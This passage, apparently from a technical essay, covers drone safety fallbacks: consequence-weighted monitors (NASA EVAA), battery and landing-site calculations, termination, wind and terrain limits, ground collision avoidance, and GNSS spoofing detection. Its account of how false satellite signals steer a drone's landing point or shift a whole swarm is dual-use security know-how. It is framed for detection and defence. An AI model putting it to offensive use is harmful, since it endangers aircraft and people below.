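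The rules put human safety above property and property above the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. They may even allow the drone to be destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* accordingly classes an air collision as a loss of life and a ground collision as a loss of property. The ridge drone should therefore hit the hillside if that is the only way to avoid the light aircraft.

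The consequences of the same violation can change from place to place, so a fixed order of monitors can lead to the wrong action. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked collisions first, the geofence second and the battery last. Suppose the drone can avoid a tree only by crossing a geofence. If the fence protects nesting birds from noise, a brief crossing is better than a crash. If it protects the approach to a runway, hitting the tree is better, because crossing could put the drone in front of an aircraft full of people. Neither ranking collisions first nor ranking the geofence first works in both places. EVAA can keep the same monitors and change the rules that weigh the consequences.

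A designer still has to write these rules, which must account for likelihood as well as harm. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person should not always outweigh the certain loss of the drone. Two monitors with almost equally severe consequences could also keep taking control from each other, so the designer would need a gap like the one that prevents chattering between the primary and the fallback.

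Responding only to the hazard with the highest consequence also leaves the other hazard in place. A drone that descends to avoid another aircraft could hit a hillside when a turn would have avoided both. Skoog's plan for EVAA's second phase includes a list of "non-viable maneuvers by consequence", which would presumably let the system reject such a descent if a better manoeuvre exists.

Flight tests of the first version began in May 2017 on a small drone. Skoog shows a conflict between waypoint following, a geofence and ground avoidance near an obstacle 600 ft (183 m) tall, but gives no success rate. The pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests of the later version. NASA reports that in simulators this version avoided mid-air collisions far more often than standards under consideration for small drones would require, and that its forced-landing system was at least as safe as a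 human pilot flying by sight in rural and wilderness areas. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) adds that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards. These are the project's own claims and include no comparison with a fixed priority order, so the case for weighing consequences depends more on the reasoning behind it than on the tests.

### A low battery above a road

Suppose the ridge drone is 40 m above a busy road in a 10 m/s wind when its charge falls to 13% and the battery rule triggers a takeover. The drone uses 0.1% of its charge per second in any kind of flight and descends at 1 m/s, so landing from 40 m uses 4%. The table ignores turns, acceleration and differences in ground height.

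| Site | Distance | Ground speed | Charge to get there | Charge left after landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road below | 0 m | – | 0% | 9% |
| Steep scrub, across the wind | 100 m | 11 m/s | 1% | 8% |
| Meadow, upwind | 500 m | 5 m/s | 10% | None: 1% short |
| Forest clearing, downwind | 1,500 m | 25 m/s | 6% | 3% |

Suppose the nearest good landing site on the map is a meadow, but the drone would run out of charge while descending towards it. A clearing three times as far away is within reach. A planner that picked the closest site would choose the wrong one.

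If the battery always has priority, the drone lands on the road with 9% of its charge unused. If avoiding people always has priority and the drone does not land, it hovers for 130 seconds, then drops and hits the road at about 28 m/s. Neither fixed order works, because the battery problem becomes more urgent with every second of flight. At 13% charge, delaying the landing does little harm. At 10%, the drone must leave for the clearing at once or lose the chance to reach it, so it can hover for at most 30 seconds.

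A monitor that compared consequences would therefore delay the landing, but delay alone would not save the drone. SOTER's battery module can only land the drone where it is, so the Moral Compass's only options would be to land on the road now or land there later. The battery monitor also needs a manoeuvre that flies the drone to the clearing, and should trigger it based on the charge needed to get there and land. PX4's distance-aware return works on this principle, but its emergency battery level does not and could bring the drone down on the road.

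Reaching the clearing still depends on the wind, because the drone has at most 90 seconds to get there and so needs an average tail wind of at least 1.7 m/s. If the wind might drop behind the trees, the scrub is safer for people. Landing there would probably break the propellers and damage the parcel, but that is acceptable under NASA's order of priority, which puts people before property.

### When the fallback is failing too

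A fallback may also fail, because it shares the fault that caused the takeover or because something else breaks during the descent, so engineers usually provide another action that needs less equipment. When PX4 loses the position estimate it needs for an autonomous flight, it returns home if it still has a valid position on the map and lands if it has only a local position estimate. A multirotor without any position estimate descends, and the wind can carry it sideways.

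The planner by Tekaslan and Atkins falls back on a Dubins path when its search runs out of allotted steps, which happened in 18 of the 1,000 emergencies in the airspace tests. The Dubins method failed in seven other emergencies, in which the aircraft started too close to its goal, but the search succeeded in those. At least one of the two methods therefore found a path in every emergency.

The response to a fault can also hide the fault. PX4 can detect a failed motor by comparing the electric current it draws with the current expected for its command. Depending on the aircraft, the software may then stop using that motor or switch off the one opposite. A stopped motor may appear healthy again because it has no command and draws no current, so PX4 keeps it marked as failed until the end of the flight. Otherwise, a fallback could switch the motor back on during the landing.

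EVAA has an integrity manager that checks the system's health and whether its data are consistent. Hook and Skoog add a second switch for when integrity degrades, so the safety monitors can keep working under emergency conditions. On the ridge flight, a forced landing with a weak motor would still need to avoid the power line beside the field. Engineers therefore shouldn't turn off the other monitors just because the drone is in an emergency, although they may have to accept smaller margins.

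Each failed attempt uses up height and battery charge. If the fallback starts a return without a valid position and searches for a landing field only after the return fails, the nearest field may be out of reach. The fallback can avoid this by checking what each action requires before starting it and by keeping one simpler action available throughout.

### When terminating the flight does the least harm

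Termination accepts a crash or a parachute landing here to prevent a possible crash somewhere worse. For people on the ground, it is the better choice when

risk here < chance that the fallback fails × risk where it would then crash

Suppose the damaged ridge drone is above an empty hillside, where a crash has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody. Its fallback has a 90% chance of landing safely in the village a few hundred metres away, but a crash there has a 1 in 50 chance of hitting somebody. Flying on therefore carries a risk of 1 in 500 (0.1 × 1/50), 20 times the risk of terminating the flight at once, so the drone should terminate. If the same fault occurs when the drone is already above the village, terminating carries a risk of 1 in 50, and trying to land is ten times safer.

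The drone keeps moving forwards after its motors stop. If it is flying at 15 m/s at a height of 50 m, it lands about 48 m ahead, ignoring air resistance, so the hillside has to be empty there as well as directly below.

A parachute makes termination acceptable in more places. The development version of PX4 can terminate the flight instead of descending without a position estimate, an option meant for drones with parachutes. Suppose the ridge drone is 40 m up in a wind of 10 m/s. During a blind descent at 1 m/s, it could drift almost 400 m in 40 seconds. Under a parachute that sinks at 5 m/s, it would drift about 80 m. It would hit the ground harder, but in a much smaller and more predictable area. The same version can also terminate the flight at the emergency battery level, so that a drone with a parachute can come down under some control after losing power.

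Parachutes need height to open. By default, PX4's tilt check waits one second before it reports a failure. If the drone falls freely during that second and the 1.5 seconds the parachute takes to open, it loses about 31 m. Below that height, even a motor controller that is performing poorly may be safer than the parachute.

Termination is also hard to undo. PX4 disables it by default, and operators must also remove a separate software lock before a geofence can trigger it. PX4's kill switch stops the motors without opening a parachute. The motors can restart if the operator reverses the switch within 5 seconds, but a drone falling from 50 m hits the ground before those 5 seconds are up. Termination therefore needs stronger evidence than milder actions do, unless the drone is about to enter a place where a crash would be much worse.

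## Rules for terrain and severe weather

A fallback controller can only use the height, battery charge and landing sites that remain when it takes over. Bad weather in mountains reduces all three at once, so keeping the drone away is often safer than relying on the fallback. "Keep away from mountains in extreme weather" is a sound rule, but it has to be written as limits that software can check.

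### Why mountains make bad weather worse

Wind rises on the exposed side of a ridge and sinks on the sheltered side. Behind a steep crest, the flow can separate from the slope and break into turbulent eddies, which push a drone up, down and sideways within seconds. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), which US university researchers wrote for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that turbulence and extreme wind shear (a sharp change in wind over a short distance) significantly degrade the performance of drones flying low in cities. Ridges are larger than buildings but disturb the wind in a similar way.

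Rising air also cools, and its moisture may form cloud over the crest. Below freezing, the droplets can freeze onto the propellers and spoil their shape, so the motors draw more power and produce less thrust. The cloud also hides the slope from the cameras. With a reaction time of one second, the ridge drone needs 37.5 m to stop from full speed in still air, so if its camera range falls to 15 m, it has to slow to about 8 m/s. Cold reduces both the energy and the power the battery can deliver. Steep or wooded ground offers few places to land if the drone has to come down.

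These effects add up. A drone that can climb at 4 m/s can survive ice that cuts its best climb to 3 m/s, or air that sinks at 3 m/s, but the two together leave it unable to climb. Separate limits, each reasonable for its own hazard, could allow this flight.

### Climbing through sinking air

Suppose the depot is on the sheltered side of the ridge, and a 10 m/s wind blows over the crest from the village. The drone flies at 15 m/s through the air but at only 5 m/s over the ground, so the last kilometre to the crest takes 200 seconds. Its change in height over that kilometre is

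height gained = (best climb − sink) × distance / (airspeed − headwind)

| Sink | With a 5 m/s headwind | With a 10 m/s headwind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | +400 m | +800 m |
| 3 m/s | +100 m | +200 m |
| 4 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| 5 m/s | −100 m | −200 m |

If the air sinks 2 m/s faster, a gain of 200 m becomes a loss of 200 m. The headwind increases the gain or loss because it keeps the drone in the sinking air for longer. The drone gains height during that extra time if it can climb faster than the air sinks, but if the air sinks faster, it loses height while the ground below is rising.

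The drone can escape the sinking air by flying back downwind. Halfway through the kilometre, with the air sinking at 5 m/s, it has lost 100 m of altitude. If it flies on, it will lose another 100 m. Once it has turned round, it covers the 500 m back in 20 seconds and loses only 20 m.

A rule for this approach could have three parts:

- The drone enters the last kilometre only if the forecast sink is at most 2 m/s, half its best climb.
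- It first climbs to 50 m above the crest, outside the sinking air.
- If it falls 10 m below its planned height while already climbing as hard as it can, it turns back downwind.

If the air turns out to be sinking at 5 m/s, the drone reaches the third limit after 10 seconds, only 50 m into the sinking air. If the turn takes 6 seconds, the drone loses roughly 20 m of its 50 m margin. The third limit also works when ice or a weak motor causes the height loss, because it depends on height lost rather than measured wind.

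### Flying home against the wind

On another day, the wind blows from the depot towards the village at 12 m/s. The drone covers the 3 km to the village at 27 m/s, in 111 seconds. Flying back against the wind, it would make only 3 m/s over the ground and need 1,000 seconds. If the battery drains at 0.1% per second, as in the earlier example above the road, the outward flight uses 11% of the charge and the return would use 100%. The drone would reach the village with 89% of its charge, too little to return without recharging.

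| Wind | Time out | Time back | Charge for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 200 s | 200 s | 40% |
| 5 m/s | 150 s | 300 s | 45% |
| 9 m/s | 125 s | 500 s | 63% |
| 11 m/s | 115 s | 750 s | 87% |
| 12 m/s | 111 s | 1,000 s | 111% |
| 13 m/s | 107 s | 1,500 s | 161% |

The return time grows without limit as the wind approaches the drone's airspeed, so small errors in the forecast matter most in strong winds. If the drone keeps 12% of its charge for landing, it can make the round trip in winds up to 11 m/s. To allow for a forecast that is 2 m/s too low, the operator should set the departure limit at 9 m/s.

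The drone should repeat the calculation during the flight with the latest wind estimate, because the wind may strengthen after takeoff. It turns back when its remaining charge is just enough for the flight home and the landing reserve, as in PX4's distance-aware return.

In a 12 m/s tail wind, a drone that left with a full battery would have to turn back after 88 seconds, 2.4 km from home and with 91% of its charge left. With a 2 m/s allowance for error in the wind estimate, it would have to turn back after 31 seconds, 850 m from home. The large gap between these results is a good reason not to start the flight.

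A headwind on the way out is less dangerous than one on the way back, although the round trip takes just as long. The drone flies the slow leg first, and if it uses too much charge, it can turn round and fly home with the wind behind it.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Weather limits do not protect the drone from a planner that steers it into a hillside on a calm day. The best-established protection comes from crewed fighters. *Automatic ground collision avoidance* is a takeover system that flies an aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force magazine article, describes how it works on the F-16:

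1. The system predicts the jet's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares the path with a terrain map stored on board.
2. If a crash looks likely, the system prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls it into a climb at 5 g.
4. Once the jet is on a safe path, the system returns control to the pilot.

The designers set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because a system that interferes too often soon stops preventing them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study for the FAA of the same idea in light aircraft, note that pilots often ignore or disable warning systems that are prone to needless alerts. The system therefore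 waits until almost the last moment when an escape would still work.

That moment depends on the escape manoeuvre. Suppose the ridge drone flies at full speed in still air towards a cliff whose top is 60 m above it. Climbing over the cliff takes 15 seconds and 225 m. A level turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² needs 45 m, and braking needs 22.5 m. If the system could only climb, it would have to take control 225 m from the cliff on every approach, even when the planner was about to turn away. If it can also turn or brake, it can wait much longer. A winged drone cannot brake to a hover, so it gains most from a choice of turns.

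An F-16 can rely on a single escape manoeuvre because it climbs powerfully. Autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2 g. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki report early flight data suggesting that a system limited to such gentle manoeuvres can still have few needless activations if it has several escape paths. In a US Air Force thesis, *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, Gahan (2019) also developed and flight-tested a version with several paths.

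### The record on fighters and light aircraft

The Air Force's tests, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro. If those fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. The system later saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over 3 miles (4.8 km) to under 4,400 ft (1.3 km) before the system pulled it up.

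AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since it entered service on F-16s in 2014, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a later press tally of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system. These are strong results for a takeover system, since each save very probably prevented a crash. But the tallies count only successes, so they do not show what share of dangerous situations the system resolves.

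LeClair and colleagues propose a *risk ratio* that also counts the system's failures. It divides the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it could not have prevented, collisions it tried and failed to prevent, and collisions it caused. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and the three groups contain 10, 5 and 3 crashes, the ratio is 0.18. A ratio above 1 would mean the system caused more collisions than it prevented.

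They would allow some of these failures far more often than others. The system could fail to clear the terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but a fault could create a new danger of collision only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. A failed rescue leaves the aircraft no worse off than before, whereas a false takeover can crash a healthy one. The proposed target for needless but harmless activations is one in 1,000 hours at 1,000 ft (305 m) or more above mountains, and it loosens to one in 10 hours at the lowest clearance. The looser figure is probably more relevant to delivery drones, which fly low all the time.

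LeClair and colleagues base their proposals on 53 test flights, totalling 61.3 hours, in a light aircraft running NASA's EVAA software with a commercial autopilot. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely activated needlessly, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the software. The flying time was too short to confirm a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, and the team argues that designers need large numbers of randomised simulations to find such rare failures.

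### Versions on small drones

NASA put the system on a small winged drone in 2012. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that the ground-avoidance software ran on an Android smartphone linked to a small autopilot. On the last two flights, over desert hills in California, the system flew the drone up and away from mountainous terrain five times. The drone also crossed ridges five times, with and without a choice of escape paths. Having a choice noticeably reduced needless activations. A photograph in NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows the drone in a hard right climbing turn away from a rocky ridge.

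Carrying the phone on board mattered because the drone repeatedly lost its link to the ground station just as it had to avoid the mountain. According to Skoog, who managed the project, the system still began its recoveries reliably and close to the last possible moment. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on a small drone, but a few test flights cannot show how often it would fail in daily use. A multirotor would need its own escape manoeuvres.

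### Errors in the terrain model

Ground avoidance depends on estimates of the terrain's height and the drone's position. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*. Their model combines US government elevation data with satellite images in which a neural network marks woods, buildings, roads and water. The elevation points are 1 to 10 m apart, depending on the area, and give the height of the bare earth, excluding trees and buildings.

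Widely spaced elevation points can miss a sharp crest. If a ridge has 45-degree slopes and its crest lies midway between two points 10 m apart, the crest is 5 m higher than either point. Russell Bernal and colleagues list peaks missing from the terrain model as a collision risk. They also warn that the model can smooth over gullies. The drone is then higher above the ground than the model shows, and may be too high for its camera software to work well.

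Their tests progress from single software components to complete missions, from pure simulation through simulation with real flight hardware to outdoor flights, and from easy to difficult terrain. Testers link each mission step to the errors that could affect it, such as a wrong satellite position or a late camera image. When an outdoor test fails, they return to smaller tests to find the cause. For example, one drone reliably passed messages to another in simulation with real hardware, but delays in the field caused some messages to be lost, so the team had to change the code.

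In field tests, drones pointed a camera at a known position, and the team calculated where the line of sight met the terrain model. The horizontal error averaged about 1.5 m and reached 4.2 m, while the elevation error stayed below 1 m. When the drones had to locate a person in the image, some errors exceeded 10 m.

Many of the problems came from errors in the drone's measured position and altitude, not from the map. At a site where the model put the ground at 274 to 275 m above sea level, the same drone, while on the ground, measured its altitude as 280 m in one test and 270 to 272 m in another on the same day. The overestimate is the dangerous error for terrain avoidance, because the drone would fly 5 or 6 m lower than it should. At another site, poor satellite geometry made a drone fly consistently too far to the left, and it almost hit some trees.

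These tests do not establish how well such a model would work on the ridge. The team flew over farmland, including a gully with about 6 m of relief, and ran only ground-based tests at its steepest site, a 16 m toboggan hill. The simulations included the Rocky Mountains, but the team described the risks from the missing peaks and smoothed gullies without measuring them.

### Measuring and predicting the wind

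A drone can carry a wind sensor, but its propellers disturb the air around it. Folk (2026), in *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, cites an experiment in which this disturbance reached about two and a half rotor diameters. With 30 cm propellers, the sensor would have to sit about 75 cm away from them.

The alternative is to infer the wind from the drone's motion. If a hovering drone has to tilt 10 degrees to stay in place, the sideways part of its thrust would accelerate it at about 1.7 m/s² in still air, so drag from the wind must be cancelling that acceleration. If earlier flights showed that each 1 m/s of airspeed produces 0.17 m/s² of drag, the wind speed is about 10 m/s.

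Folk's filter makes this calculation continuously and also works while the drone is moving. For a quadrotor, it estimates 16 numbers: three each for attitude, rotation, velocity and wind, and one for the speed of each rotor. At every step, it predicts these numbers from the motor commands and a model of the drone, then corrects them with the measurements. Only the accelerometer responds directly to the wind. Folk showed mathematically that the measurements are enough to recover all 16 numbers.

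He tested the filter in 50 simulations with random masses, drag coefficients and winds. The average winds were only −3 to 3 m/s, much weaker than on the ridge flight, and the filter leaves out a form of drag that matters more at higher speeds. It also requires the drone's mass. If the software did not account for a heavy parcel, the extra thrust needed to carry it could produce a false reading of sinking air.

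A bigger limitation is that the filter estimates the wind only at the drone's current position. To predict the wind nearby, Folk gives a neural network this estimate together with laser measurements of the surrounding buildings. Folk trained the network on thousands of wind simulations on small maps and tested it on larger maps not used in training. A planner then compares many possible paths through the predicted wind, weighing their energy use and distance from obstacles. Folk reports lower crash rates and energy use in simulated cities.

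He also flew a small quadrotor among model buildings at a NASA wind tunnel whose 1,134 separately controlled fans can produce winds of up to 16 m/s. The prediction and planning software ran in real time on a computer suitable for flight, but the computer was not on board the drone, and the laser readings were simulated. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough, but not that it works with a real laser sensor outdoors.

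The method would need substantial changes for the ridge. It predicts only horizontal wind, on the assumption that vertical wind is negligible deep between closely spaced buildings, but vertical wind is the main danger behind a crest. One version covers a 25 m square around the drone, which extends only 12.5 m ahead, and the ridge drone needs 22.5 m to stop. An earlier network by Achermann and colleagues, which Folk describes, may be a better starting point. It predicts wind in three dimensions over mountain ridges from a few measurements, though it requires a terrain map.

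### Using the wind in routes and clearances

Route planners can use even a simple wind estimate. Standard Dubins paths, made of arcs and straight lines, ignore the wind. *Extensions to the Dubins Airplane Method* (Schopferer, 2020) adds steady wind and the aircraft's limits on climb and thrust. In wind, a circling aircraft traces a series of stretched loops over the ground. The tilt-wing drone described earlier, turning with a radius of 76 m at 25 m/s, would drift about 190 m during one full circle in a 10 m/s wind, which could carry it into the side of a narrow valley.

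Schopferer's method requires the horizontal airspeed to exceed the wind speed by a comfortable margin, because the calculation becomes unstable as the ground speed approaches zero. The margin is also sensible in practice, as the return flight at 3 m/s shows. But the method assumes the same wind everywhere, so it would miss the sinking air behind the ridge, and engineers have to allow for that air with extra height.

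For the ridge drone, the clearance above the mapped crest might include:

| Allowance | Height |
|---|---|
| Trees missing from the elevation data | 20 m |
| Altitude reading too high | 6 m |
| Horizontal position error of 4 m on a 45-degree slope | 4 m |
| Air sinking at 5 m/s for 10 s, with full climb after 1 s | 14 m |
| Total | 44 m |

The 50 m used in the approach rule includes a small margin, but it would not be enough if the map had also missed a crest between two widely spaced points and the trees were taller than expected.

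### Fixed and adaptive weather limits

Commercial drones commonly use fixed weather limits. FlytBase's *Failsafes*, a guide to drone-operations software, describes how the operator can set a wind speed and a rainfall trigger, each with its own action. PX4's wind limit works similarly. Such a limit needs only one measurement, but the danger of a given wind depends on where the drone is and what it has to do next.

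An *adaptive* limit instead calculates what the measured conditions mean for the flight. The table compares it with a fixed limit of 9 m/s.

| Situation | Fixed limit | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m from home, 12 m/s headwind home, 60% charge | Triggers | Continues: the return uses 17% |
| 3 km from home, 8 m/s headwind home, 40% charge | Does not trigger | Triggers earlier: the return now needs 43% |
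| Sheltered side of the ridge, 6 m/s wind, air sinking at 4 m/s | Does not trigger | Triggers: the drone cannot climb |

Adaptive limits can also cover visibility. ASSURE demonstrated a measure of image quality that could help engineers decide how much extra safety margin a controller needs when the camera's view is poor. The drone would then fly more slowly in fog, instead of only stopping the flight when visibility fell below a single limit.

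An adaptive limit depends on estimates that can be wrong. A wind estimate 3 m/s too low would relax the limit when the drone needed it most, and a lull between gusts could have the same effect. Engineers can make the limit tighten at once but relax only after several calm minutes, and they can add a fixed maximum that no estimate can raise. The ridge drone might adjust its turning point to the measured wind but never cross the crest in wind above 9 m/s. Engineers must still use judgement to set the maximum because, as ASSURE notes, data on drone hazards and accidents are scarce.

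### When avoiding the mountains is more dangerous

An avoidance rule can trap a drone that is already inside the area it should avoid. Suppose the wind is blowing from the depot at 8 m/s when the ridge drone leaves, but rises to 12 m/s after the drone crosses the crest. The drone is now 500 m into the village's valley, on the sheltered side, where the air is sinking at 5 m/s. A rule that requires leaving the mountains by the shortest route would send it back to the crest. At 3 m/s over the ground, this would take 167 seconds. Even at full climb, the drone would lose 167 m of altitude while flying towards rising ground.

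The meadow by the village is 1 km downwind, or 37 seconds away. It lies in the valley that the rule forbids, but it is the only landing site the drone can reach. The rule should therefore forbid drones from entering the valley in strong wind, but not require those already inside to leave. A drone inside the valley should go to the safest site it can reach. Its state is recoverable only if the fallback is allowed to land there.

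Ground avoidance needs a similar exception for landing, when the drone approaches the ground deliberately. LeClair and colleagues suggest strongly suppressing ground-avoidance activations near airports, where an unwanted manoeuvre close to the ground would be especially dangerous. A delivery drone could suppress them only in a narrow column above its chosen landing site. If the column were too wide, the drone would also lose its protection against hitting a hillside next to the site.

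The drone must decide whether to cross the crest at least 100 m before reaching it. With a 12 m/s tail wind, it moves at 27 m/s over the ground and needs about 100 m to stop, including a one-second reaction time. Deciding by then lets it stop on the exposed side, where the air is rising. If the crest is 1.5 km from the depot, the drone reaches it with 94% of its charge and needs 50% to fly home, so it can still turn back easily.

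At that check, the drone can estimate the wind only on the exposed side. It cannot measure the sinking air beyond the crest without flying into it. The rule therefore also needs a forecast or readings from a weather station in the village. If neither is available, the drone should turn back.

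## Jamming, false position signals and tampering

The weather rules for the ridge allow for inaccurate measurements but not for deliberately falsified ones. When wind pushes the drone, its sensors register the push. A person who transmits false satellite signals changes the reading itself and can keep it within every limit that the monitor checks. The same person can instead push a reading past a limit to trigger a takeover while the drone is flying normally.

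Duplicate equipment also loses much of its value against false position signals. A false signal that misleads one satellite receiver will probably mislead a second one at the same moment, because both use the same signals. The drone needs a sensor that doesn't depend on satellite signals.

### What the drone can still trust

*Jamming* uses radio noise to stop a receiver from picking up a signal. *Spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. *Tampering* changes the drone's software, settings or hardware. Each type of interference leaves the drone with different information and fallbacks.

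| Attack | What the drone can still trust | Fallbacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the control link | All its sensors, including satellite position | Continue, return, divert or land |
| Jamming of satellite navigation | Inertial sensors, barometer, cameras and distance sensors, and its last position for a short time | Hold by camera, fly to a nearby site or land |
| False satellite signals | The same sensors, if satellite data have not corrected them, and the last position that passed a cross-check | Stop using satellites, then act as for jamming |
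| Altered software | Only parts that the altered program cannot change | Slow down, land or terminate, on the command of a separate monitor |

Jamming is usually easier to handle than spoofing because the receiver can report that it has no position. Spoofing has already disrupted the missions of US border-protection drones near Mexico, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

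### Why returning home can be wrong

A drone that has lost only its control link can fly home, since it still has a good position. With a false position, the same action is dangerous. The drone flies until its *believed* position matches home, so it arrives at

actual landing point = home − position error

If false signals place the ridge drone 300 m north of its true position, it will cross the ridge 300 m south of the saddle on its planned route and land 300 m south of the depot. If the crest there is 60 m higher than the saddle and the drone planned to clear the saddle by 50 m, it will hit the slope 10 m below the top, even with a perfect height reading. If the error changes during the flight, the landing point moves too, so whoever transmits the signals can influence where the drone lands.

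False position signals can also mislead a drone that uses satellites to hold position. If the false position drifts east at 1 m/s, the drone flies west at 1 m/s to compensate. It has to hold position relative to the ground instead, for example with a downward-facing camera. To land immediately, the drone only needs to know its height and tilt and control its thrust, but it can no longer rely on its map to tell whether it is above a meadow or a reservoir.

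A fallback for a suspected false position should first drop satellite data from the state estimate. PX4's rule of returning home while the position is valid does not guarantee this, because a false position can pass PX4's validity test.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a monitor can compare the movement calculated from their readings with the change in the satellite position. The monitor can easily reject a jump of 100 m in a tenth of a second, but a slow drift in the satellite position is much harder to detect because every independent sensor also drifts.

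Suppose a downward camera measures the drone's speed to within 0.2 m/s. A position estimated from those measurements can be off by up to 12 m after a minute. A false position signal that drifts at 0.5 m/s would be 30 m off by then, so the monitor can detect that it disagrees with the camera, but one that drifts at 0.1 m/s would be only 6 m off, which could be camera error.

The comparison also fails if one of the two sources depends on the other. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes this problem in crewed aircraft, whose inertial reference system takes periodic corrections from GPS. False GPS positions corrupted the inertial system too, so it was no longer an independent check. A drone's state estimate combines its sensor data in much the same way, so the monitor needs a separate estimate that has received no satellite correction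 since the last position the monitor had good reason to trust.

Height sensors can check the drone's reported position without accumulating horizontal drift. The barometer gives the ridge drone's altitude and a laser gives its distance from the ground, and the difference is the altitude of the ground. If the map shows ground at 400 m under the reported position but the drone measures 340 m, either the position or the map is wrong. This check works well on a ridge but badly over a flat field, where the ground altitude is the same at every position.

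The receiver can also examine the signals themselves. When an antenna tilts, signals from satellites in different parts of the sky strengthen and weaken by different amounts, and the paper on antenna orientation describes a test for signals that break this pattern. A multirotor tilts whenever it accelerates, so it might be able to run such a test during normal flight. Another defence, *navigation message authentication*, adds a cryptographic proof that the satellite operator wrote the message. It exposes forged messages, but not genuine ones that somebody rebroadcasts with a delay, because their proof is still valid. The survey of drone traffic security favours combining satellite data with inertial or visual measurements on small drones, though it warns that simple checks are less effective against stealthy spoofing.

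### Flying on without satellites

Once the drone stops using satellites, its position becomes less certain every second. A constant accelerometer error b causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds, because the error builds up first in the speed and then in the position. A constant error in a speed sensor causes a position error that grows only in proportion to time.

| Time without satellites | Accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² | Speed error of 0.5 m/s |
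|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 30 s | 22.5 m | 15 m |
| 60 s | 90 m | 30 m |
| 120 s | 360 m | 60 m |

The fallback has to account for this growth when it chooses a landing site. Suppose the ridge drone is 500 m beyond the crest in still air, 1 km from the meadow by the village and 2 km from the depot, and has a speed error of 0.5 m/s. It reaches the meadow after 67 seconds with an error of about 33 m, which is good enough if the meadow is 100 m across. At the depot the error would be 67 m, and the drone would have to cross the ridge to get there. After a minute without satellites, it would need 70 m of clearance over the crest instead of the calculated 44 m, because a sideways error of 30 m on a 45-degree slope is also a height error of 30 m.

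Recent results suggest that a drone can do considerably better than this, at least under good conditions. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) reports a simulated flight of 445 seconds without satellites, vision or odometry (measuring motion step by step from sensor data). The position was off by 29.7 m at the end, and the average error, calculated from the paper's figure for accumulated error, was 10.4 m. This was a single run, and the paper does not claim that its method is statistically better than others.

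Outdoor flights give stronger evidence. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that won a German competition. The 9 km course ran through towns, forest and open fields. Drones had to stay below 25 m and could not use satellite positioning or map the area from the air beforehand.

Their drone estimated its motion with a camera and inertial sensors, and used a laser scanner to map the 30 to 60 m square around it. The software then looked for the same pattern of height steps in public survey data. In the competition it ignored steps of less than 5 m, which removed cars and bushes but left buildings and trees. A *particle filter*, which keeps many candidate positions and favours those that fit the measurements, combined the matches with the estimated motion. The team reports kilometre-scale flights with much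 less drift than with the motion estimate alone.

The waypoint positions were also uncertain by about 20 m. When the drone came within 15 m of a waypoint's expected position, it started looking for a marker flag with its camera, and flew a square search pattern if it saw none. A delivery drone could find a marked emergency landing site the same way, without a precise position.

The system started from a known take-off point, so a drone that may need to switch to it as a fallback in mid-flight should run it from take-off, without satellite corrections. It also needs tall objects, and a bare crest may have none. Werner and colleagues found other weaknesses in the usual substitutes for satellite positioning. One visual mapping program lost track over surfaces without texture in simulation, and steel-reinforced runways disturbed the compass.

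### Checks within a group of drones

Drones that fly together can compare positions to detect false signals. If one transmitter sends the same false signals to all of them, they all calculate nearly the same position, and a monitor with data on their real spacing will flag the mismatch. A more sophisticated attack can shift the whole group by about the same amount and preserve its shape, so comparing relative positions will not reveal it.

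Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, found a trace that remains in the raw signals. A wave from a satellite 20,000 km away is practically flat when it reaches the group, whereas a wave from a nearby transmitter is curved. A drone at distance q from the middle of the group, measured across the signal's direction, receives the curved wave later by a distance of

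q² / (2d)

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 m from the middle and a transmitter 5 km away, this is 20 cm. For a real satellite it is less than a millimetre. An attacker can delay the signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and cannot flatten the wave.

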